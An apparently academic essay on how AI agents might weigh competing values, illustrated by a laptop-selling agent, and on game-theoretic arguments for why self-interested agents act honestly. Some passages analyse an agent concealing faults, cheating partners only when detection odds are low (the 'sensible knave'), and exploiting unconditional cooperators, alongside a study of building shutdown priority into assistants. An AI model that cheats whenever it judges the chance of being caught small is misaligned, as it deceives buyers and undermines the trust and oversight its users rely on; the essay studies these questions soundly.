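Strict priority makes more sense for something the agent should never trade away. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, which means that enough small gains, however small, add up to more than any large one. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lower-priority value outweighs a higher-priority one.

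Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply this to an AI assistant that should shut down when a person tells it to. They give each option two numbers, one for obedience and one for success at the task. The assistant compares the success numbers only if the obedience numbers are equal. Adding a bonus for obedience to a single total would not work. A fixed bonus would have to exceed what the assistant could gain from all its tasks together, and no fixed bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the assistant could no longer tell a good way of doing a task from a bad one, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2.

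The laptop agent could do the same with honesty. The first number is 1 if the agent conceals no fault and 0 if it does, and the second is the total in dollars. Silent gets (0, 190), Disclose (1, 245) and Repair (1, 225), so the agent picks Disclose. A $1,000 bonus for honesty would give the same result here, but it would fail if one dishonest contract covered a hundred laptops and brought in an extra $4,000. With two separate numbers, an honest option ranks above a dishonest one however large the contract. Money still matters because a yes-or-no test of honesty produces many ties, unlike a profit measured in cents.

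Uncertainty makes it harder to put one value above all others. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to fetch coffee by car. Similarly, if the laptop agent's first priority were to maximize the probability that the buyer knows about the fault, it would spend its whole profit on phone calls to raise that probability from 99.98% to 99.99%. A test of the agent's own conduct, such as whether the listing's title mentions the fault, avoids this problem because the agent can be sure of passing it.

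Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the priority for shutdown into the assistant instead of having it learn this from people's choices. If the training examples didn't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, the assistant would learn to prefer shutting down always or never, depending on which was more common in the data. They leave how to implement their two-number utility in a real system to future work.

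### Minimum standards and targets

A designer can also set a minimum on some scales and let the agent maximise another. Suppose the laptop agent must not lose any rating points, must have at least an 85% chance of keeping its partner, and should then make as much money as possible. Silent fails both minimums. Disclose and Repair meet both, and Disclose earns more, so the agent picks Disclose.

This rule needs no exchange rate, but someone has to set the standards. If the partner's minimum were 92%, the agent would pick Repair, and if it were 96%, no action would qualify. Small errors near a standard can also have large effects. If the forecast for Disclose fell from 90% to 84%, the agent would give up $40 to repair the battery, but a fall from 90% to 86% would change nothing.

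Each standard also implies a price. Raising the partner's minimum from 90% to 95% costs the seller $40, or $8 per percentage point. An agent can report this cost to its owner, who may find it easier to judge than the abstract question of what a partner is worth.

In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) set a target for each value and let the agent miss it with a penalty. Their example is a robot that orders meals for an older person, whose values are desire, health, wealth and sustainability. The robot tracks how well each value is satisfied, and this level falls over time if nothing promotes the value. For each possible meal, the robot works out how far each value would remain below its target, squares that shortfall and multiplies it by the value's importance in the situation. It adds up the results and picks the meal with the lowest total. With all four values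 equally important, it chose a frozen meal. When wealth overrode everything else, it chose toast. The designer supplied the targets, the importance of each value and the effects of every meal.

Squaring penalizes one large shortfall more than two moderate ones, so this rule can pick the middle option that a weighted sum can't. If both scales have a target of 10 and equal importance, (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have a penalty of 100, while (4, 4) has 36 + 36 = 72. For the laptop, with a target of three equal-value steps on every scale, the penalty is about 2.2 for Disclose, 9.1 for Repair and 18 for Silent.

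The formula does not reward exceeding a target or penalise falling back towards it. This works for a diet, where a slice of birthday cake does little harm after a healthy month, but it works badly for honesty. If the laptop seller had a target rating of 70, falling from 80 to 74 would carry no penalty, so a seller with a good record could cheat until its rating fell to the target.

### Counting ranks

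Rank voting needs only the order of the actions on each scale. In the Borda count, the best of the three actions on each scale gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Repair gets 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 points, Disclose gets 3 and Silent gets 2, so the agent repairs the battery.

The result would be the same if Silent earned $10,000, because the count doesn't measure how large each difference is. The result also depends on how the designer divides the columns. If the designer merged the rating and the partner into a single goodwill scale, all three actions would tie at 2 points.

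Adding options that nobody would choose can also change the winner, which breaks the last of Arrow's conditions. Suppose the agent could also disclose the fault and ship a week late, for a profit of $50, no change in rating and an 85% chance of keeping the partner, or ship two weeks late, for $40, a one-point drop in rating and an 80% chance. Both options are worse than Disclose on every scale. With five options, each scale gives 4 points to the best, down to 0 for the worst, and Disclose now beats Repair by 9 points to 8. Someone who wanted the agent to disclose instead of repairing could therefore change its choice by adding useless options to its list.

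The agent's choice would also depend on whether it decided in stages. It would pick Disclose if it compared all five options at once, but Repair if it first chose among the three shipping dates and then compared the winner with Silent and Repair. Benavoli and colleagues treat making the same choice either way as a minimal requirement of rationality.

### Shortlists and ranges of prices

A more cautious rule keeps every undominated option. Applying it requires knowing only which direction is better on each scale. It would remove the two late shipments but none of the three original actions. Adding scales usually leaves more options on the list, since an option is removed only if another option matches or beats it on every scale.

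An agent can shorten the list if it knows roughly what a rating point is worth. Suppose the partner's trade is worth $200 and the owner's range for v, the price of a point, widens to $5–$20. Disclose beats Silent by 20 + 7v dollars, which is positive at every price in the range. Disclose's lead over Repair is 30 − 2v dollars, which falls from $20 at the lowest price to −$10 at the highest. As with the narrower range, the agent can reject Silent but can't rank Disclose and Repair.

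The agent now has a set of utility functions, one for each price, like Wang's ensemble of scoring models. Its conclusions depend on how wide the set is. If the partner's trade might be worth only $10, then at $5 a point Silent totals $76 and Disclose $74, and the agent can no longer reject Silent.

An agent can use such a set of utility functions to make a shortlist in two ways. It can keep every option that no one rival beats under all the functions, or keep only the options that are best under at least one. For the laptop, both methods leave Disclose and Repair. They give different results for the options (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) when every weighting is allowed. The second method drops (4, 4) because it is never the best, while the first keeps it because neither of the other options beats it under every weighting.

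The agent could instead give each price a probability and take the average. If every price from $5 to $20 is equally likely, the average is $12.50 and Disclose beats Repair by $5. But averaging turns the set back into one utility function. That makes sense if there is a correct price the agent doesn't know, but much less sense if the owner has no exact price.

A program can learn such a set of utility functions from people's choices if people may decline to pick a winner. Benavoli and colleagues gave a simulated chooser two utility functions and let it keep both options when the functions disagreed. From 100 choices, their program recovered utility functions that explained those choices. Chatbot developers, by contrast, commonly show people two answers and make them pick one. Someone forced to choose between Disclose and Repair without preferring either may pick Disclose on Monday and Repair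 on Tuesday. A program that assumes a single utility function will treat the change as a mistake.

That misreading can affect whether an agent asks for help. Suppose the laptop agent thinks the price of a point is equally likely to be $10 or $20. Disclose and Repair are then each worth $255 on average. If the agent asks an owner who knows the price, the owner will choose Disclose at $10 and Repair at $20, for an average of $260, so asking is worth $5. But if the agent is certain that the price is $20 and thinks the owner picks the wrong action a quarter of the time, it expects to lose $2.50 by asking, so it will choose Repair without asking.

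Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent uncertain about a person's utility function always does at least as well by deferring to that person, provided the person makes no mistakes and asking is free. They also prove that an agent with no uncertainty never gains by deferring to someone who makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulated cases, agents that kept only a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. These results give designers a reason to record hesitation instead of replacing it with a single estimate.

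### Exploiting an agent that leaves options unranked

Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent must rank every pair of options, because otherwise a money pump can exploit it. Suppose the laptop agent uses the $5 to $20 range and has a contract with a dealer who offers to change the terms:

1. The agent starts with a contract to disclose the fault and sell for a profit of $61.
2. The dealer offers to replace it with a contract to repair the battery, for a profit of $20. Neither contract is better, so the agent may accept, and it does.
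3. The dealer then offers a contract to disclose the fault for a profit of $60. Again neither is better, and the agent accepts.

The agent now has its original contract with a dollar less profit. The dealer can repeat the trick at $59, then $58, and so on, but Disclose and Repair are unranked only while Disclose's profit is between $40 and $70. The agent will refuse to leave Repair once the offer falls to $40, so it loses less than $21. There is no such limit for the agent with circular preferences, which prefers every switch rather than merely having no objection to it.

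The philosopher Elliott Thornley, among others, has replied that an agent can leave options unranked and still avoid the loss if it refuses any option that is worse than one it has already given up. The laptop agent has given up Disclose at $61, so it refuses Disclose at $60 and keeps the contract to repair, which is no worse than the one it started with. It could still accept Disclose at $62.

Critics find it odd that an option no longer available can affect a choice. Two agents with the same preferences and current offers could choose differently because only one of them once had a better offer. That seems a minor drawback if it keeps agents from losing money, and people often refuse a deal because they turned down a better version of it earlier.

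The rule does require the agent to remember more than one sale, however. Suppose the agent repairs the first laptop when it could have disclosed the fault for $69, then discloses the fault in a second, similar laptop for $41 when it could have repaired it. Each choice is permissible alone, but disclosing the first fault and repairing the second laptop would have earned the agent $28 more, with the same effects on its rating and its partner. To avoid such losses, the agent has to compare whole series of choices, which means keeping to one cut-off between Disclose and Repair. Over many sales it will act much as if it had settled on a single price for a rating point, although any price in the range would have worked. An agent that starts every conversation afresh can't follow the rule, and copies of an agent that work in parallel would need a shared record.

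### Where working designs get their weights

Researchers have built or proposed agents around most of these rules, and each design needs a source for its weights or priorities. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, examined 57 papers on agents that reason with values and found that many designs rank values by importance. Their review assumes that the people affected have already chosen the agent's values, so it leaves out that choice, which is much of the difficulty.

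One early design was BVG, short for Beliefs, Values and Goals, which Antunes and Coelho introduced in 1999. The agent evaluates a situation on several values and uses the results to choose among its goals. It also adjusts how it decides based on the consequences of its actions. In *Redesigning the Agents’ Decision Machinery* (2000), they added emotion as a control on the decision process and considered where the agent's goals come from. Learning from consequences still requires a standard for judging them. If the laptop seller judged each sale by the money it received that week, it would learn to choose Silent.

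In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney resolve conflicts between values by comparing arguments. An argument for an action consists of the circumstances, what the action would achieve and which value it would promote. In the laptop example, one argument might be that concealing the fault would earn $100 and so promote profit. A competing argument might be that telling the buyer would help keep the partner and so promote trust. In value-based argumentation, the audience is whoever the agent has to satisfy, and an attack on an argument fails if the audience ranks that argument's value above the attacking argument's. An audience that puts trust above profit therefore rejects the argument for Silent.

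This is close to strict priority and can ignore amounts just as completely. Its advantage is that people can inspect the agent's reasons. For example, an owner who doubts that the partner would leave can challenge that claim without changing the ranking of values.

The ranking might come from human needs instead of an audience's taste. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, considers the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food and shelter first, then safety, belonging, esteem and personal fulfilment. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the hierarchy explains why it is right to store food in summer instead of playing. If the laptop's battery could catch fire, the buyer's safety would rank above the seller's esteem, so the agent should warn the buyer whatever the profit. If the fault only shortens the battery's life, the hierarchy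 gives much less guidance. Bench-Capon also sees a difficulty later in the fable, when the grasshopper is starving. Its need for food ranks above the ant's wish to feast, but feeding it would excuse its decision to play all summer.

A designer can avoid choosing a weight for reputation by having the agent work out how reputation affects outcomes. *Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network* (Rens, Nayak and Meyer, 2018) proposes an agent that plans several steps ahead in an uncertain world. In the paper's example, an attempt to trade succeeds with probability 0.9 if the other party thinks well of the agent and 0.1 if it thinks badly of it. If a successful trade earned $20, an attempt would be worth $18 with the good reputation and $2 with the bad one. The value of a good reputation then comes from the trades it makes more likely, as in the calculation of what a rating point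 is worth.

In Rens and colleagues' approach, a designer must still supply an impact function, which scores the effect of every action on every agent from −1 to 1. All the agents share this function, so the approach assumes that they already agree on a common scale. Someone outside the system also sets how fast the agents revise their opinions of one another.

Another weakness in how these agents combine opinions is that a seller with a bad reputation could damage an honest competitor by praising it. An agent multiplies each opinion it hears about a third party by its own rating of whoever holds that opinion. If it rates a seller at −0.5 and that seller rates a rival at 0.5, the product is −0.25, which counts against the rival.

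In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a separate reward for each value. Some methods combine the rewards with fixed weights before training, as the designers of language models often do. Others train a collection of policies, each with a different balance between the values, and let the user compare their actual results, such as average profit and average rating, before choosing one. But a method that finds its policies by trying different weighted sums will miss options like (4, 4).

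A program can also try to infer the weights from people's choices, but this is difficult when the values rise and fall together. In the laptop table, the action that is better for the rating is always better for the partner too, so someone who saw an owner choose Repair could not tell which of the two the owner cared about.

*On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, 2025) automates the scoring of actions against values. A language model reads a description of each action and scores how far it promotes or damages each of 19 human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The agent combines these scores with the importance it gives each value and can choose the action that fits its priorities best. The researchers tested the design on simulated British voters, who chose between summaries of the Labour and Conservative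 parties' ideologies.

To combine the scores, they use the Choquet integral, a version of the weighted sum in which a group of values can have more or less weight than its members' separate weights added together. Suppose reputation and trust each have a weight of 0.6 alone but only 0.9 together, because they overlap. An action that promotes reputation by 0.5 and trust by 0.3 gets 0.3 × 0.9 for promoting both by at least 0.3, plus 0.2 × 0.6 for the extra reputation, for a total of 0.39. An ordinary weighted sum would give it 0.48. Using the Choquet integral could stop the laptop agent from counting the same goodwill twice.

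Whoever sets up the agent still supplies the importance weights, and Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez chose the adjustments for overlap themselves. The language model learns from texts already labelled with the values they promote or damage. It also judges only the description of an action, so a seller who described Silent as "a quick sale at a fair price" might get a good score for it. The design therefore needs descriptions from someone with no stake in the choice.

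### The rules compared

| Rule | Information needed | Choice for the laptop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | An exact price for every scale | Disclose, at $5 a point and $200 for the partner's trade | Can never pick some undominated options |
| Highest lowest score | A common scale | Disclose | Ignores all but the lowest score |
| Strict priority | An order of importance for the scales | Silent with money first; Repair with the rating or the partner first | Lower values matter only in ties |
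| Honesty first, then dollars | A clear test of honesty and prices for everything else | Disclose | Tiny risks can outweigh everything else if the test depends on uncertain outcomes |
| Minimum standards, then most money | A minimum for the rating and for the partner | Disclose, with no loss of rating and at least 85% for the partner | Small changes near a standard can reverse the choice |
| Smallest squared shortfall | Targets, importance weights and comparable units | Disclose, with a target of three steps on each scale | Allows harm at no cost while a value is above its target |
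| Borda count | The order of the actions on each scale | Repair | Options nobody wants can change the winner |
| Keep all undominated options | Which direction is better on each scale | All three remain | Often removes nothing |
| Range of prices | The lowest and highest reasonable prices | Disclose and Repair remain, at $5 to $20 a point | Leaves the last choice open and needs memory to avoid money pumps |

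## Why would a self-interested agent behave ethically among its peers?

A designer can make the laptop seller honest by ranking honesty above money. If the seller cares only about its own profit, rating and partner, it needs a reason of its own. The usual argument that it has one goes in four steps:

1. Whatever an agent's long-term goal is, it can usually achieve more if other agents cooperate with it.
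2. Cooperating is risky, so other agents cooperate only with those they can rely on.
3. They can't see an agent's motives directly, so they judge its reliability by its conduct.
4. The agent therefore has reason to keep its promises, tell the truth and not exploit its partners.

The first step depends little on the agent's goal, since an agent that wants to cure a disease needs suppliers just as much as one that wants to get rich. The second step holds best among peer agents, who can refuse to deal with one another. The third is the weakest, because agents see only some of what others do. Game theorists have worked out how much agents need to see for this step to hold.

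### Cheating a regular partner

Suppose the seller and its regular partner swap used goods once a month, and each has to ship before seeing what the other has sent. An honest agent ships what it described, and a cheat ships something worse. The seller's payoffs are:

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | 2 | 0 |
| Seller cheats | 3 | 1 |

The partner's payoffs mirror these, so the exchange is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cheating earns one point more whatever the partner does, but if both cheat, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if neither had cheated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) uses the same numbers for Edna Ullmann-Margalit's story of two soldiers who must each decide whether to hold a mountain pass against an enemy or flee. Promising to stay doesn't help them, because each would do better by breaking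 the promise.

Repeating the exchange changes the calculation. Suppose the partner is honest until the seller cheats, and then cheats in every later month. By cheating, the seller gains 1 this month. From next month on it gets 1 instead of 2, so it loses 1 a month. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ / (1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when this is at least 1, which means that

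δ ≥ 1/2

The seller has no incentive to cheat if δ, the chance of another exchange, is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8, the seller would gain 1 point by cheating but lose 4.

The partner may not realise that the seller has cheated, since a battery that dies early could be bad luck. If the partner notices with probability d, the seller's expected loss from cheating is d × δ / (1 − δ). At δ = 0.8 this is 4d, so honesty pays when d is at least 1/4. At δ = 0.9 the threshold falls to 1/9. At δ = 0.5 the partner has to notice every time, and at lower values of δ honesty doesn't pay even then. These thresholds are the same for a seller that plans to keep cheating until the partner notices.

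Ending all cooperation after one offence is harsh, and a milder response can work as well. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A seller that cheats a tit-for-tat partner once and then acts honestly again gains 1 and loses 2 the following month, so the threshold is again δ = 1/2.

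Nowak (2006) explains in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* that tit-for-tat copes badly with accidents. If one of two tit-for-tat players ships a faulty item by mistake, they then take turns cheating each other and average 1.5 points instead of 2. A generous version sometimes overlooks an offence. Under Nowak's formula, it forgives half of them with these payoffs, which is slightly too lenient unless the future counts as much as the present. At δ = 0.8, a cheat would gain 1 point now and lose only 0.8 on average later. At that δ, the partner could forgive up to three offences in eight without making cheating profitable.

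Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move did well and changes it otherwise. After an accident, two such players both cheat once and then return to honesty. Nowak considers this strategy better than tit-for-tat at keeping cooperation going, but it needs larger gains from cooperation than those in this table. Here, a player who cheats deliberately gains 1 and then loses 1 a month later, so cheating is slightly more profitable than honesty whenever δ is below 1.

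### Honesty towards strangers

Most buyers will never deal with the same seller again, so they can't reward its honesty themselves, but other agents can if they hear about it. This is indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who are known to have helped others. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to an economy that uses reputation as money.

In his model, strangers meet in pairs, and one can help the other by giving up c to provide a larger benefit b. In the monthly exchange, both agents make this choice at the same time. Shipping honest goods loses the sender 1 point and gives the other agent 2. Defectors never help, and cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Let q be the probability of knowing a stranger's record.

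Among cooperators, an agent that helps and receives help gets b − c. A lone defector pays nothing and receives help only from those who don't know its record, so it gets b(1 − q) on average. Cooperating is better when b − c is greater than b(1 − q), or

q > c / b

With b = 2 and c = 1, strangers have to know the record more than half the time. Nowak's rule for repeat partners has the same form, with the probability of another round in place of q, and gives the threshold of 1/2 found above.

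Disclosing the laptop's fault instead of concealing it costs the seller $40. Suppose the warning is worth $100 to a buyer, and every agent in this market buys as often as it sells. Honesty then pays if q, the chance that a stranger knows an agent's record, is above 40%. If the warning is worth only $50, q has to be above 80%. Only accurate records count towards q, so it may be close to zero in a registry like ERC-8004, where almost no feedback cites a payment, however many ratings an agent has.

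### Why a record must say whom an agent refused

In a system called image scoring, each agent's record shows only whether it helped or refused the last agent it met. A seller that meets a known cheat ought to refuse to deal. But refusing damages the seller's own record, so the next stranger may refuse to deal with it.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows that helping is worthwhile for an agent if the resulting increase in its chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the long-run value of a good reputation, exceeds the cost of helping. Under image scoring, helping a cheat improves an agent's reputation as much as helping an honest agent does, so if helping honest agents is worthwhile, helping cheats is too. But if everybody helps cheats, cheating has no penalty. According to *Social norms and group-bounded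 indirect reciprocity*, theorists found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to help when they meant to.

The solution is to record the other agent's standing as well. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable despite mistakes and found eight, now known as the "leading eight". Under all of them, an agent in good standing keeps it by helping others in good standing and loses it by refusing them. It can refuse an agent in bad standing without losing its own good standing. An agent in bad standing can regain good standing by helping one that has it.

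The eight rules differ mainly in how they treat an agent that helps a cheat. *Stern-Judging*, one of the stricter rules, gives the helper a bad name. Under this rule, a good name is worth exactly b in the long run by Glynatsi and colleagues' formula, where b is the benefit of being helped once. If the marketplace records the wrong standing with probability μ, helping an honest agent raises the helper's chance of a good name from μ to 1 − μ. Cooperation is therefore stable when (1 − 2μ)b is greater than c, the cost of helping. With b = 2 and c = 1, it is stable as long as the marketplace gets fewer than a quarter of its records wrong.

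An average rating doesn't make this distinction. A complaint that the seller cancelled an order lowers the seller's score by the same amount whether the buyer was honest or a known fraud. Glynatsi and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on who is in good standing. Agents that rely on different marketplaces won't always agree, so a seller that refuses to serve a cheat may look like a cheat to agents whose records show the buyer in good standing.

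### A market of cheats is stable too

The conditions so far show when honest agents have no reason to start cheating. They don't show that cheats have a reason to become honest. At δ = 0.8, an agent's total payoffs over the whole series of monthly exchanges are:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays tit-for-tat | 10 | 4 |
| Agent always cheats | 7 | 5 |

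An agent among tit-for-tat players earns 10 if it is honest and 7 if it cheats. If all its peers cheat, it earns 4 by being honest and 5 by cheating. A lone cooperator among strangers also does worse than the defectors around it, because it gives up some of its own payoff to help them without knowing their records and gets nothing back.

With these payoffs, tit-for-tat does better than cheating once more than a quarter of an agent's partners play it. A few honest agents can therefore do well by trading mainly with one another, even if they make up less than a quarter of the market. But an honest newcomer that picks partners at random in a market of cheats will lose money.

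Repeated dealing has therefore turned a dilemma into a coordination problem, in which the best choice depends on what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar view of social norms from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. She argues that people follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to do so.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson showed that almost any norm, even a bad one, can become stable if enough members of a group punish those who break it. Suppose laptop dealers stop trading with anyone who discloses battery faults, because disclosure lowers prices for all of them. A seller that cares about its future trade now has the same kind of reason to hide faults as it had to reveal them. The four-step argument assumes that a reliable partner is an honest one, but these dealers consider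 a partner reliable if it keeps quiet about faults.

### The Foole and the sensible knave

Since Plato, philosophers have tried to show that self-interest and morality agree. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes answers the Foole, a character who holds that it is sometimes reasonable to break a promise after the other side has kept theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents the case as a game between Claudia, who acts first, and Laura. With the payoffs used here, if Claudia keeps her promise, Laura gets 2 for keeping hers and 3 for breaking it. If Claudia expects Laura to reason like the Foole, she won't keep her own promise, and both end up with 1.

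Hobbes replies that nobody can survive for long without allies. A group that protects its members will admit people who think it reasonable to break their promises only if it misjudges them, and they can't safely count on that mistake. In the monthly exchange, the equivalent punishment is exile from all trade. If an exiled agent gets 0 points, a cheat loses 2 points a month instead of 1. At δ = 0.8, honesty is then worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least 1/8, half the earlier figure.

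This reply works best against people who let others know how they think. The "sensible knave" in David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) keeps his reasoning to himself. He agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and cheats only when it seems safe.

The knave's reasoning fits the detection formula, because the threshold applies to each deal separately. Suppose a partner would notice cheating 60% of the time in nine deals out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The average chance of detection is 54.5%, well above the 25% needed to deter cheating at δ = 0.8, so an agent that had to cheat on every deal or on none would be honest. The knave cheats only on the tenth deal, gaining 1 point against an expected loss of about 0.2.

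Hume doubted that any argument would persuade someone who felt no reluctance to cheat. He pointed to the peace of mind that honest people enjoy, and observed that knaves tend to give in to one temptation too many and get caught. Peace of mind is no reason for an agent that has nothing like it. The second point also applies to machines, because a machine that cheats has to estimate its chance of being caught. If it puts the chance at 5% when the true figure is 30%, it loses at least 1.2 points on average for a gain of 1. However, this is only a reason to estimate more carefully, and an agent that estimates well can still profit from cheating.

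### Gauthier's answer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that an agent should consider which disposition best serves its interests, because its disposition affects who will deal with it at all. In his view, the knave goes wrong by considering only which action benefits him once a partner has agreed to deal.

He compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, even when cheating them would bring a higher payoff, and refuses to cooperate with anyone else. Suppose such agents meet once, with no future dealings and no records. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximisers would get 2 each, while a straightforward maximiser would always get 1, because nobody would cooperate with it. If dispositions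 were invisible, cheating would bring the higher payoff.

Gauthier thought that people are in between, with dispositions that others can partly see. Let s be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, m the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and f the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. Everyone gets at least 1 unless a cheat fools them. On average, a constrained maximiser gets

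1 + sm − (1 − s)f

because it gains 1 by cooperating with its own kind and loses 1 when fooled. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 + 2sf, since fooling someone gains it 2. Constraint pays better when

m / f > 1 + 1 / s

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than the others only when their chance of recognising a fellow cooperator (m) is more than three times their chance of being fooled (f). With m = 0.8 and f = 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.3 and the others 1.2. If f rises to 0.3, constrained maximisers average 1.25 and the others 1.3. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, m must be more than eleven times f, so a lone constrained maximiser again does badly.

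Computer simulations offer some support for Gauthier's emphasis on recognition. In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya report that simulated populations cooperate more when agents can recognise one another's intentions, make commitments or apologise. But a real trading agent would have to infer a stranger's intentions from the stranger's own messages, which a practised cheat can make look honest.

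A more basic objection is that even after finding a cooperative partner, a constrained maximiser could still cheat and get 3 instead of 2. If it is free to reconsider, it seems to have no reason to hold back. One answer is that the disposition is a fixed mechanism, which makes the agent cooperate without making cooperation the rational choice at that moment. Another is that the agent has come to prefer acting morally, so it is maximising its utility in the ordinary way but with a new utility function, much like the prisoners in the earlier example once they valued trustworthiness for itself.

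### Players written as programs

Programs fit the description of a fixed mechanism better than people do, and the philosopher Peter Danielson made use of this in the early 1990s. In *Artificial Morality*, he wrote moral and amoral players as programs and ran them against one another in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The moral players, which could communicate, test one another's principles and copy the ones that worked, did better than the amoral ones.

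An encyclopedia article, also called *Artificial Morality*, says that these early researchers expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, such as cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. The article says Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms later expected less of ethics. Danielson's result doesn't contradict game theory, because letting players test each other's programs changes the game. In the ordinary version, cheating has no effect on what the other player does, but a player that can read a cheat's program first can refuse to cooperate.

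The simplest such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies get 2 each, and anyone who submits a different program gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single game, but even a trivial difference between the two programs would prevent it. Language-model agents are harder to read than Danielson's players. A company rarely lets a rival inspect its model or instructions, and even its own researchers can't reliably tell from a model's internal numbers whether the model will keep a promise.

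Danielson's most successful player, the reciprocal cooperator, is less kind than the word "moral" suggests. It cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. It exploits players that cooperate with everyone, scoring 3 against them where a gentler conditional cooperator would score 2. Against other conditional cooperators and cheats, the two do equally well. Danielson titled a chapter "A Moral Monster?", which is a fair question. A selling agent that follows this policy will be honest with buyers who check the battery and cheat those who never complain.

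### Applying the argument to machines

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, thought that machines would eventually develop ethics because ethics helps societies succeed. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he described a moral code as a set of rules that spread because societies that followed them prospered, even though the rules often went against individual members' interests. Many of the rules deal with situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Others guard against long-term harms that nobody in the society understands, so Hall thought people who rewrite their code by reasoning alone tend to make it worse.

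Hall expected that robots with consciences would "appear and thrive", but he didn't want to wait for machines to evolve ethics by themselves, because he thought many societies of AIs would first destroy themselves by fighting. He also opposed programming machines to treat humans as a special case, because machines cleverer than their designers would find loopholes. He wanted to give them an ethics that would be as valuable to them as to us.

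Hall's explanation applies to whole societies and doesn't show that ethical conduct is in each agent's interest. A society of honest sellers may outperform a society of cheats, but a single cheat among honest sellers can still do best of all. Hall accepts this, which is why he thinks machines need a conscience that can override self-interest. His argument therefore gives designers a reason to build honest machines, without giving a selfish machine a reason to become honest.

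*How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) also starts from the needs of society. Cooperation produces resources and requires trust, and ethics is one way a society gets its members to act in trustworthy ways. When everyone drives on the same side of the road, everyone travels faster and more safely. People who trust their neighbours not to rob them spend less on protection. An agent that only maximises its own reward will exploit others' trust until they stop offering it.

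Trust in a whole marketplace is hard to protect through self-interest, because it resembles what economists call a public good. Suppose four agents can each put $10 into a pool, which doubles and is then shared equally. If all contribute, each ends up with $20. But each $10 contribution returns only $5 to the agent that made it, so a selfish agent keeps its money. Similarly, one dishonest sale makes buyers slightly warier of every seller, and the cheat suffers only a small part of the harm.

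The threat of exclusion applies only to the agent that cheats. Kuipers expects people to deny opportunities to robots that can't follow social norms, though he notes that for now only the robots' designers, makers and owners care about the loss. He is sceptical of repeated-game calculations, which require a lot of knowledge and computing and usually assume that agents play one simple game for ever. In *Trust and Cooperation*, he calls these models fragile, partly because they give different results for finite and infinite series of games. He would therefore put trustworthiness directly into the utility function. He worries that if many agents use badly built utility models, they will reduce the trust that a society needs to deal with problems such as climate change.

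In *Ethics for Robots* (2018), the philosopher Derek Leben derives a decision rule from the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures. He argues that moral theories are attempts to solve this problem, and that engineers should judge a machine's ethics by how well it solves it. He favours a contractarian theory, in which moral rules are those people would agree to, and draws on John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. The resulting rule, maximin, is to choose the action that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible.

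Under maximin, both agents should be honest in the monthly exchange, because the worse-off agent then gets 2, compared with 1 if both cheat and 0 if only one does. Maximising the total gives the same answer, since 2 + 2 is more than 3 + 0. But if an agent got 5 for cheating an honest partner, the total would be higher when only one agent cheated, while honesty would still be the maximin choice.

Hall had already criticised Rawls's use of maximin. The rule makes sense if an enemy will choose your place in society, but Rawls supposes that you don't know what your place will be. Hall would use the average instead. Someone with an even chance of being either agent would then prefer the one-sided cheating, which averages 2.5 points, to honesty, which averages 2. Even if Leben is right about the best rule, a machine that follows it among cheats will get 0 points in every exchange unless it also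 stops cooperating with them. Leben, like Hall, is addressing whoever designs the machines.

Software agents might instead work out their own ethical code. Nallur and Collier, in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (2019), propose a tournament in which agents play many different games, such as a hundred rounds of one game followed by a hundred of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents can recognise one another from game to game, simulate the consequences of their actions, and propose rules for others to accept or reject. Rules that benefit the agents survive, and those that most agents still follow at the end become the group's ethics. Nallur and Collier take the idea of socially formed morality from Hume and that of rational agreement from Gauthier.

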